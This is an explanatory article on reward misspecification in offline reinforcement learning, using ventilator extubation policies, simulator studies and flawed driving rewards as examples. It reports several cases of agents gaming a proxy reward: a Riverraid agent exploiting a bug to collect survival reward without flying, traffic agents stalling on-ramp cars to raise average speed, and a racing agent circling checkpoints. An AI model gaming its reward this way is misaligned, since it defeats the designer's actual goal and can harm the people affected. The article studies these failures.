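# Reward misspecification in batch reinforcement learning: finding the constraints a designer left out

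## Learning from past records with a written reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising a numerical score, the reward. In batch reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of past records, such as the charts of patients whom doctors have already treated. The reward's designer, often an expert in the field, may write a reward that doesn't match what they want. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification. For example, the designer may leave out a limit that practitioners routinely follow, and a policy trained on the reward may then break it.

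### The ventilator decision

Most published cases come from intensive care, and taking a patient off a mechanical ventilator is a good example for introducing the vocabulary. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports that around 40 percent of intensive care patients are on a ventilator at any given hour. Doctors must decide when to remove the breathing tube (extubation). Prolonged ventilation is associated with pneumonia, delirium, drug dependence and higher mortality. If the tube comes out too early, it may have to go back in (reintubation), which lengthens the stay further. Doctors therefore tend to wait, and they have reason to. A 2025 clinical review, *Bridging the Gap*, reports that extubation fails in 10 to 20 percent of patients even when they have met every criterion and passed a breathing trial, and that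 mortality after a failure is 20 to 50 percent.

The state describes the patient at one moment. In the 2017 study it was a list of 32 numbers covering age, weight, vital signs, ventilator settings, sedative doses and time on the ventilator so far. The action is what the decision-maker does next. Prasad and colleagues allowed eight actions, each combining ventilator on or off with one of four levels of sedation, and a new choice every ten minutes. Prasad's later paper with Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reduced the choice to ventilator on or off, once an hour.

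A logged trajectory is one patient's recorded sequence of states, actions and outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. In a hospital, it combines the habits of many doctors.

At each step the reward function assigns a number to what happened. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards when that policy makes the decisions. The 2020 study used γ = 0.9 with hourly steps, which leaves a penalty ten hours away with about 35 percent of its weight and a penalty two days away with well under 1 percent. Reintubation often comes a day or more after the tube is removed. To keep the penalty from losing most of its weight, Prasad and colleagues applied it during the hours off the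 ventilator that precede a reintubation, instead of at the reintubation itself.

### Learning without trial

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the program records the result and changes the policy, and the new policy acts again. In batch learning, the program receives the records once, and nobody uses the policy until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred "offline" because "batch" can also describe methods that go back for more data, but both names refer to the same problem.

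Medicine is the obvious setting for learning from past records. Doctors would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy, and Levine and colleagues (2020) considered using a half-trained one out of the question. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) likewise says the field relies on old records because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Education and finance also fit the pattern Levine and colleagues describe, in which deploying an untested policy is risky but logging current practice is fairly easy.

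In trial-based learning, the policy corrects an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and receiving less reward than expected. Batch learning can't make this correction because its records are fixed. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a policy that recommends dangerously high airway pressures because a narrow, biased set of past patients happened to do well on them. The cause is thin support, meaning that the records contain too few examples of the action in that kind of state, and it can occur even when the reward is faultless. Most offline algorithms now guard against it with some form of pessimism, which means assuming a low value for actions the data do not support.

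Trying out a policy also exposes bad rewards. Engineers who work with robots commonly adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on their own experience and conversations in industry. The designer of a ventilator policy has no such behaviour to observe, only the written reward, the records, and what can be calculated from them.

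### The reward as a weighted sum

Designers usually have several aims at once, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them up with weights. Let φ be a list of features, each a number computed from the state and action, and let w be a list of weights of the same length. The reward is then

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

The 2020 ventilator reward has three features, which penalize time on the ventilator beyond 48 hours, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the ventilator. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, since doubling every weight would not change any decision.

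This form has a convenient consequence, which Abbeel and Ng derived in a few lines. The value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of w·φ over time. The weights do not change from step to step, so they can come outside the expectation:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φₜ] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φₜ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under π. It describes what the policy does in the units the designer chose, and for a fixed policy it does not depend on the weights.

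As an invented example, suppose that for patients already two days into ventilation, a cautious policy has feature expectations of (−4, −0.2, −0.5) for duration, reintubation and abnormal vital signs, while an eager policy has (−1, −1.5, −2). With all the weight on duration, w = (1, 0, 0), the cautious policy scores −4 and the eager one −1, so training would favour the eager one. With weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the scores are −1.02 and −1.5, so the order flips even though neither policy has changed. Actual systems are also sensitive to the weights. Prasad and colleagues reported in 2017 that their learned policies depended considerably on the relative weights of the reward's seven components.

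The formula also shows two ways a designer can leave something out. The designer may include a feature but give it too little weight, in which case a better w exists, or φ may have no entry for it at all. Suppose a hospital unit avoids extubating patients at night, when fewer staff are on hand to put a tube back. None of the three penalties depends on the hour of the day, so no choice of weights can express that rule.

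More complex rewards have the same structure. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians on a ventilator reward. It gives up to one point per step for keeping seven measurements, each weighted 1 or 2, in safe ranges, and adds credit for ventilator-free days. The designers foresaw that a policy could collect points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator longer, so they also subtracted one point per step.

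### Limits as constraints

A weighted sum treats everything as tradable. Enough saved ventilator time will pay for another reintubation, at a rate the weights fix. Practitioners often think about limits differently, as lines that no gain elsewhere justifies crossing, and a constrained Markov decision process comes closer to that. It keeps the reward and adds a separate cost function c, with a ceiling κ on the total. In the offline version that Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the task is to find the policy that solves

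maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ

using recorded data alone. The general definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows any number of costs, each with its own ceiling.

For the ventilator, c could be 1 when an extubation ends in reintubation and 0 otherwise. If we ignore discounting and count one extubation per patient, κ = 0.1 permits failure in one patient out of ten, the low end of the range in the clinical review. A doctor can argue about that number far more easily than about whether reintubation deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5.

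However, the ceiling applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it while treating a few patients terribly. Zhao warns that an expected-cost limit may not be enough for rare, severe harms. The ceiling also helps only with constraints that someone has named. An omitted constraint here is one that practitioners follow but the written reward does not express, and a designer who never thought of it will not have written a cost function for it either.

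### Estimating a policy from other people's decisions

Before anyone uses a learned policy, someone has to estimate its value, and the records show what happened under the doctors' policy. Off-policy evaluation is the name for this problem. The classic approach reweights the past. Each logged trajectory receives an importance weight ρ, the probability of its recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy:

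ρ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here b is the behaviour policy, whose probabilities analysts normally have to estimate from the same records. If the doctors extubated in some state 20 percent of the time and the new policy would do so 60 percent of the time, a patient whose doctor extubated gets a factor of 3 for that step. The average of ρ times the total reward estimates the new policy's value. Averaging ρ times φ estimates μ in the same way, as the 2020 study did.

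The estimate is correct on average, given enough data and the right probabilities. But each weight is a product over all the steps in a patient's stay. Many learned policies are deterministic, so a single disagreement at any step sets the whole weight to zero. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress how few patients keep a nonzero weight. The 2017 ventilator policy, for example, agreed with the hospital on ventilation in about 85 percent of steps. If disagreements were independent, 0.85²⁰ or about 4 percent of twenty-step trajectories would match throughout. This is only a rough indication, since disagreements surely cluster.

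The few records that remain carry very large weights. On records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, Gottesman and colleagues found that the unweighted estimators varied by many orders of magnitude more than the range of possible true values. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces this variance but adds some bias. Leaving out the ratios for later steps when weighting an earlier reward also reduces it, without adding bias.

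Effective sample size measures how bad the problem is. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples that the logged data yield for the new policy. The formula is (Σρ)²/Σρ². With ten trajectories:

- all ten weights equal to 1: 10²/10 = 10
- one weight of 9.1 and nine of 0.1: 10²/82.9 ≈ 1.2

The weights add up to 10 both times, but in the second line one patient's outcome decides nearly everything.

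Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated drug policies on 44,894 stroke patients and found an effective sample size of only about 94, or 0.21 percent, which was too small to use importance weighting. Treatment use was very uneven, with the most common treatment given about 35 times as often as the rarest. Long trajectories were not the cause, since each patient had only two decision points.

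In the 2020 ventilator study, the effective sample size depended heavily on the reward. On a test set of 3,883 admissions, it was 8 for a policy trained only to shorten ventilation and 304 for one trained only to avoid reintubation. The second figure is probably higher because that policy mostly leaves patients on the ventilator, as cautious doctors do. But its reward penalises only reintubation, so it gives no reason ever to take the tube out. A high effective sample size therefore indicates overlap with past practice and is only weak evidence that a policy is good.

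### Intended, or left out?

Suppose an expert designs a reward, trains a policy on it, and finds that the policy's actions differ systematically from the recorded ones. For example, the policy might extubate patients a day earlier than the doctors did. In 2020, Prasad and colleagues asked whether the designer intended such a difference or whether it arose "simply because the designer omitted an important constraint." They considered omission more likely. Their method, which searches for "admissible" rewards near the designer's own, relies on this assumption, but they don't report how often it holds.

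One of the question's two assumptions is that the past practitioners were "biased but reasonable". If the doctors had been flawless, departing from their decisions would gain nothing, and if they had acted at random, a departure would not be evidence against the reward. When they are biased but reasonable, a departure is evidence against the reward, but its strength is uncertain. In the ventilator example, the doctors' known bias is to wait too long before extubating, so earlier extubation could be the improvement the designer hoped for or the result of a reward that lacks a safety limit.

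The other assumption is that nobody can gather new data, which rules out a short trial of the earlier extubations that might settle the matter. The only evidence is the existing records, and the more a policy departs from what the doctors did, the fewer of their patients it matches. For the duration-only reward, the one most likely to make a reviewer suspicious, the effective sample size is eight.

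## Why expert-written rewards leave constraints out

An expert can know a rule well and still leave it out of a reward. Doctors on a unit that avoids extubating at night may never have stated the rule, because all their colleagues already know it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who rewards a self-driving car for a short journey time. Asking a human driver for a short journey would be safe, because the driver already follows traffic rules and takes care around pedestrians. People rely on such "unwritten and unspoken constraints" when they make requests of each other. A learning program has only the reward, so a rule missing from the reward has no influence on training.

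Anwar and colleagues illustrate the result with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the reward is higher the sooner the agent arrives. In the real world a lion occupies the bridge on the shorter route, but the training simulator has no lion. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route, so the expert scores worse than an agent that takes the shorter one and looks inefficient under the written reward. Doctors who keep a patient on the ventilator for an extra day look inefficient in the same way under a reward based only on ventilator time.

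### Harms, goals and weights

Records can lack a harm because practitioners are good at preventing it. If doctors never extubate patients who are too weak to cough, the charts don't show what happens when someone does, and a designer searching them for harms to penalise won't find this one. Researchers can also exclude a harm by how they select records. The 2020 ventilator study by Prasad and colleagues used 6,883 admissions, all of which ended in successful discharge, so a penalty for death in hospital would have changed nothing. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a similar shortage in methods that learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Those methods need bad trajectories as well as good ones, and collecting bad ones is too dangerous in many real settings.

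Designers leave out other goals because they are hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation service meant to improve its users' well-being, for which engineers use clicks or watch time instead. The paper cites earlier research in which this led YouTube to overemphasise watch time and harm user satisfaction. In hospitals, the easiest measures to obtain are deaths, physiological readings and severity scores, and Prasad and colleagues list earlier medical rewards based on just one of these. A patient's discomfort matters to the doctor, but the chart may show it only indirectly, as a sedative dose, or not at all.

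Even a complete list of goals needs weights, and designers mostly guess them. Doctors disagree about how to trade more time on the ventilator against the risk of removing it early, so there is no agreed figure to use. Weights are also hard to judge by eye, because the algorithm maximises total reward over many steps. A penalty of 0.01 per hour looks negligible beside a penalty of 1 for reintubation, but after 200 hours it adds up to 2. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically weighed up each state and action separately, which led them to specify the wrong task. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trace many cases of reward hacking (collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend) to misjudged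 totals of this kind. Their example is a racing program that circles through the same checkpoints for points and never finishes the race.

Designers usually refine rewards by trial and error, as Abbeel and Ng observed of engineers who work with robots. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked the teams behind published driving rewards how they had designed them, and all eight that described their process had used trial and error. In batch learning, designers can't watch the learned policy act before deployment, so an omission that a roboticist would notice quickly can go unnoticed until then. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare, still list the design of clinically meaningful rewards among the field's main technical challenges.

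### One borderline patient

The effect of a missing reward term depends on how close the decision is without it. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to extubate a patient who may or may not be ready to breathe alone. In this invented example, the chance of reintubation is 30 percent if the doctor extubates now and 10 percent after one more day on the ventilator. Reintubation adds four ventilator-days. The designer wants to shorten ventilation and writes a reward of −1 per ventilator-day, with no discounting.

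Extubating now leads to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 expected ventilator-days. Waiting leads to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. The scores are therefore −1.2 and −1.4, and a policy trained on this reward never waits. Now add a penalty of 10 for each reintubation:

- extubate now: −1.2 − 0.3 × 10 = −4.2
- wait one day: −1.4 − 0.1 × 10 = −2.4

Waiting is now clearly better. With a penalty of p, extubating at once scores −1.2 − 0.3p and waiting scores −1.4 − 0.1p, which are equal when 0.2p = 0.2, or p = 1. The policy therefore always extubates at once if the penalty is below 1 and always waits if it is above 1.

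That threshold is easier to judge by counting patients. Extubating 100 such patients now takes 120 ventilator-days and causes 30 reintubations, while waiting takes 140 ventilator-days and causes 10. Under the written reward, saving 20 ventilator-days is worth causing 20 extra reintubations. The reward includes the four extra ventilator-days that each reintubation adds, but it omits everything else about reintubation, including the high mortality after a failed extubation. Few doctors would consider all of that less bad than one more day on a ventilator.

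The two scores differ by only 0.2, but a policy that maximises reward always takes the higher one. The trained policy therefore extubates all 100 of these patients, whereas a group of doctors who leaned slightly towards extubation would still make some of them wait.

Patients differ in how much another day on the ventilator lowers their risk of reintubation. If d is that reduction, waiting adds one ventilator-day and avoids an expected loss of d(4 + p), so it is the better choice when d(4 + p) > 1. With no penalty, d has to exceed 25 percentage points. With a penalty of 10, it has to exceed about 7. Leaving out the penalty therefore reverses the decision for all patients between those two figures, and only for them. If a unit's borderline patients all fall in that range, the policy makes the wrong decision for all of them, while its other decisions look sensible.

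### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sorted reward errors into three kinds. In misweighting, the reward covers the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance, as a ventilator reward might by setting the reintubation penalty at 0.5. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as hours off the ventilator to represent recovery. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small a domain, for example by counting only reintubations within 24 hours. In the weighted sum w·φ, misweighting is an error in the weights w, and the other two are errors in the features φ.

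Pan and colleagues have no separate category for omitted goals. They classed a COVID reward that ignored political cost as ontological misspecification, though one could equally call it misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero.

To find out how such errors affect trained agents, they built nine faulty rewards, or proxies, in four simulators. The simulators cover highway traffic, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the Atari game Riverraid, and a policymaker setting COVID restrictions for a population based on Austin, Texas. They paired each proxy with a "true" reward of their own, trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. They mainly wanted to know what happens as agents get better at optimising, so they varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

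| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed monitored only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | health cost penalised too little | misweighting | no | no |
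| COVID | political cost ignored | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | smooth movement given too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | ontological | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Because results from smaller networks gave little sign of the drop, Pan and colleagues also proposed a benchmark for detecting policies that do poorly on the true reward. The count of five may be low, since the table counts the Riverraid reward that undervalued smooth movement as harmless, but the true reward eventually fell when they trained an agent on it for longer.

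In the main comparison, only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones. There were only nine cases, and the researchers chose them, so they can't establish how often each kind of error does harm. But the pattern fits the ventilator example, where a wrong weight does harm only if it is on the wrong side of the threshold.

In the traffic simulator, the intended objective was a short commute, and the proxy was a plausible substitute, high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed, because the much more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars could not get onto the highway.

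Some of the other cases are more open to argument, because whether a reward is misspecified depends on whose objective it is supposed to express. In the COVID simulator, the larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection may provoke unrest, but many public health officials would welcome the result. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues' true reward was the patient's expected cost and the proxy was health risk. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment with less risk turned out to be more expensive. A 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Health was the objective, and a reward favouring low cost was the faulty proxy.

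In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a substitute reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. It did no harm to game scores, which were also higher for larger networks, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it collects the survival reward without flying. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which call for a new reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for fixing bugs or enforcing constraints that were only implicit. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy, and many clinical constraints could go on either side. For example, a designer who remembered the rule about night-time extubation could penalise extubating at night or remove extubation from the actions available then.

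A bad proxy can agree well with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 simulated runs per policy and found a clear positive correlation in most cases, even where training on the proxy drove the true reward down. The correlation was weaker for fully trained agents than for barely trained ones, but still high. Good agreement on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what an optimised policy will do.

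All of these agents learned by trial in a simulator and were free to take any action that raised the proxy reward. A pessimistic offline algorithm stays closer to the recorded actions, so the figure of five in nine does not apply to agents trained on hospital records. But pessimism does not protect the borderline ventilator patient. Doctors extubate some patients like that early and some late, so the records include both choices, and the algorithm chooses between them based on the reward alone.

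### Later results

Also in 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises it, a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, and most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight error in the reward can be enough to turn the optimal policy away from the real goal. In its main example, an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The true reward at the goal is a large number M, and the faulty reward differs only in giving M/20 at the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. Staying at the intermediate state yields M/20 at every step, which is a higher average, so the optimal policy under the faulty reward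 stays there. Yousuf and colleagues guarded against a similar failure by subtracting one point per step from their ventilator reward.

In a 2026 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a fuller description of the goal prevents omissions. They asked the language model Gemini 3 to write rewards for three of Pan and colleagues' simulators from descriptions that varied in detail. Another model wrote the most detailed descriptions from the code of the true reward. The researchers compared how the written and true rewards ranked 500 trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

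With the detailed description, the model scored 1.00 in traffic when the goal was average speed alone, but only 0.17 when the goal also included safe distances between vehicles. For insulin dosing with health as the priority, it scored 0.21, hardly better than the 0.16 it scored with no description of the goal. These are averages of only three runs, and a clinician might do better than the model. Still, the results suggest that stating every goal is not enough, because combining the goals into one formula is a separate difficulty.

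### When an omission must do harm

An incomplete reward caused harm on the highway but not in Riverraid. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising such a reward for long enough is certain to cause harm.

In this model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. A machine changes the world to maximise a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and every attribute uses some of the resource, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

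Their first theorem shows that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. To put numbers on it, suppose that the service starts at 2 for each of those and 6 for each of the others, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The machine could then take the following path:

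| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. A designer who checked halfway would have seen both the proxy and utility rising and had no reason to stop. After the halfway point, the proxy gains another 4.1 while utility falls below its starting point.

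An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster, but the second theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below any level u, however low. First, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer included, but the guarantee fails without compactness. Diminishing returns are a common way of meeting the compactness condition, since each further gain in the rewarded attributes adds less utility and requires giving up more of the others.

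The model's assumptions are too strong for a ventilator policy. The machine in the model pursues a fixed proxy without limit, while the 2020 ventilator policy chose between two actions and the patient's body determined the rest. The damage is also limited, since no more than 100 percent of patients can be reintubated. The argument about trade-offs still applies, because an omission damages goals that compete with the rewarded one. In the ventilator example, each day saved raises the risk of reintubation. The omission did no harm in Riverraid because survival and points rose together.

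Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. In one, the person watches the world change and regularly revises the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at that point. This works in the model if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. A batch designer can't use it, because nothing changes in the world while the policy trains. The other remedy is to hold every missing attribute at its starting level, which ensures that a gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do directly when nobody has a list of the missing attributes. Staying close to past practice is a rough substitute, since past practice kept those attributes at levels doctors tolerated.

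### Published driving rewards

Some rewards that researchers have used for autonomous driving have well-documented faults. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for two imagined trips, one in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash.

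They then calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to score as well as staying parked, a threshold much like the penalty of 1 in the ventilator example. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training.

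Knox and colleagues discuss an argument for a lighter collision penalty. If the penalty is heavy, a half-trained car may correctly learn that it drives too badly to go anywhere, so it stays still and never improves. They suggest settling the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves. The argument is weak in batch learning, because nothing crashes during training. A designer who borrows weights from a project that learned by trial and error may therefore inherit a penalty that someone set low for reasons that don't apply to batch learning.

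Knox and colleagues also warn about missing attributes. For example, a reward for progress that ignores passenger comfort sets no limit on harsh acceleration. Adding terms can also cause problems. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included guidance on how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

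Trial and error had not removed the preference for crashing from these rewards. Knox and colleagues found this preference without training a policy, by comparing the total reward for two short trips.

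## Scoring past trajectories with the reward before training

A designer with hospital records can also compare total rewards for real patients instead of imagined trips. A program computes the written reward at every step of each logged trajectory and adds up the discounted rewards. Sorting the totals then ranks the patients' stays. If a stay with two reintubations ranks above an uneventful one, the reward has a fault that no training algorithm will fix. The check needs no learned policy or importance weights because it only scores what the doctors did.

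The designer also needs a second ranking to compare with the reward's. It can come from experts, such as senior clinicians who read the charts and judge which stays went better, or from recorded outcomes such as survival.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure for this comparison, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and decides which of the two is better, or that they are equally good. A program then checks which has the higher total reward. The coefficient is

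(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, an older statistic for comparing rankings. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

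Suppose a clinician compares five pairs of ventilator stays and has a preference in each:

- the reward agrees on four pairs and disagrees on one: (4 − 1)/√(5 × 5) = 0.6
- it agrees on three, disagrees on one and gives equal totals on one: (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.45

If the tied pair had been a second disagreement, the result would have been 0.2.

Anyone looking for an omitted constraint should check for ties. Suppose two stays differ only in that one patient came off the ventilator at 2 a.m. and the other at 10 a.m., and the clinician prefers the second. Equal totals suggest that the reward has no feature for the hour. A reversed pair, in which the reward favors the stay the clinician likes less, is harder to interpret because either a wrong weight or a missing feature could cause it. Exact ties will be rare if the reward includes continuous measurements such as vital signs, so a reviewer should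 also look at near-ties, which the coefficient counts as ordinary agreements or disagreements.

A high coefficient can also hide a serious fault. Muslimani and colleagues describe a driving reward that totals 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above staying parked. Most people would prefer staying parked. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and this driver make six pairs, and the reward orders the other five correctly. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, even though the pair it gets wrong would put a dangerous driver on the road. The list of disagreements is worth reading as well as the coefficient.

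### Choosing trajectories to compare

Clinicians don't have time to rank thousands of stays. To find out how many are enough, Muslimani and colleagues computed the coefficient for 54 rewards in a small grid game, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with random subsets. The subsets put the rewards in much the same order as the full set. The correlation with the full set averaged 0.83 for subsets of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100.

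Those subsets were varied by design. The 12 trajectories in the user study below, for example, came from partly trained agents, four each from poor, middling and good play. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a set confined to one region of states and actions may not reveal faults elsewhere. A hospital can't deliberately treat patients badly to widen its sample. Its records include good and bad outcomes, but all from doctors who follow largely the same rules.

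Patients also start in different conditions, which can distort the comparison. To speed up learning, designers often add a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s is the current state, s′ is the next one and Φ measures how promising a state is. This shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over an infinite trajectory the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues proved that the coefficient is unaffected by all such terms only if the two trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

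Suppose Φ is 5 for a patient admitted in fair condition and 1 for a patient admitted gravely ill. Shaping lowers their totals by 5 and 1, so if the first patient was ahead by less than 4, the order reverses, even though shaping doesn't change how either patient should be treated. Pairing patients who were about equally ill on admission avoids this problem, and clinicians will probably find such pairs easier to judge.

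### Two small user studies

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. All 11 participants had done reinforcement learning research. In the grid game, the agent has to eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward were better at avoiding hunger.

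Each participant worked under three conditions. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 percent with a plot comparing the two rankings. Average mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot. Participants also took less time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time needed to make the ranking.

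The participants' "expert" was a formula that the researchers used to rank the 12 trajectories by time without hunger. They later used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the coefficient already reflected much of the information used to judge the rewards. A clinician's ranking would be less reliable.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a real person's judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and marked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of the game's reward to match these preferences. All of them could see each trajectory's total reward, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

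Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20 percent for the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which fits one person's reward working every time and the other four never working. Participants who saw the coefficient reported 30 percent less workload, but their tuning was still slow. They made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 in the other group.

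Neither study tested the search for a missing feature. The 2026 paper assumes that the eight features are enough to express the goal, so participants only had to find good weights.

Because tuning by hand was slow, the 2026 paper also introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximise directly. Weights learned this way landed the spacecraft in 70 percent of attempts. Pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong have almost no influence on the weights, which limits the damage from mislabelled pairs. However, the paper lists "hidden context not captured by the reward features" among the causes of such pairs. An omitted constraint fits that description, so a reviewer should read those pairs before the algorithm discounts them.

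### Using outcomes to choose a reward

Recorded outcomes can replace a person's ranking. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose among rewards written by language models. It tests the method, medR, on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis.

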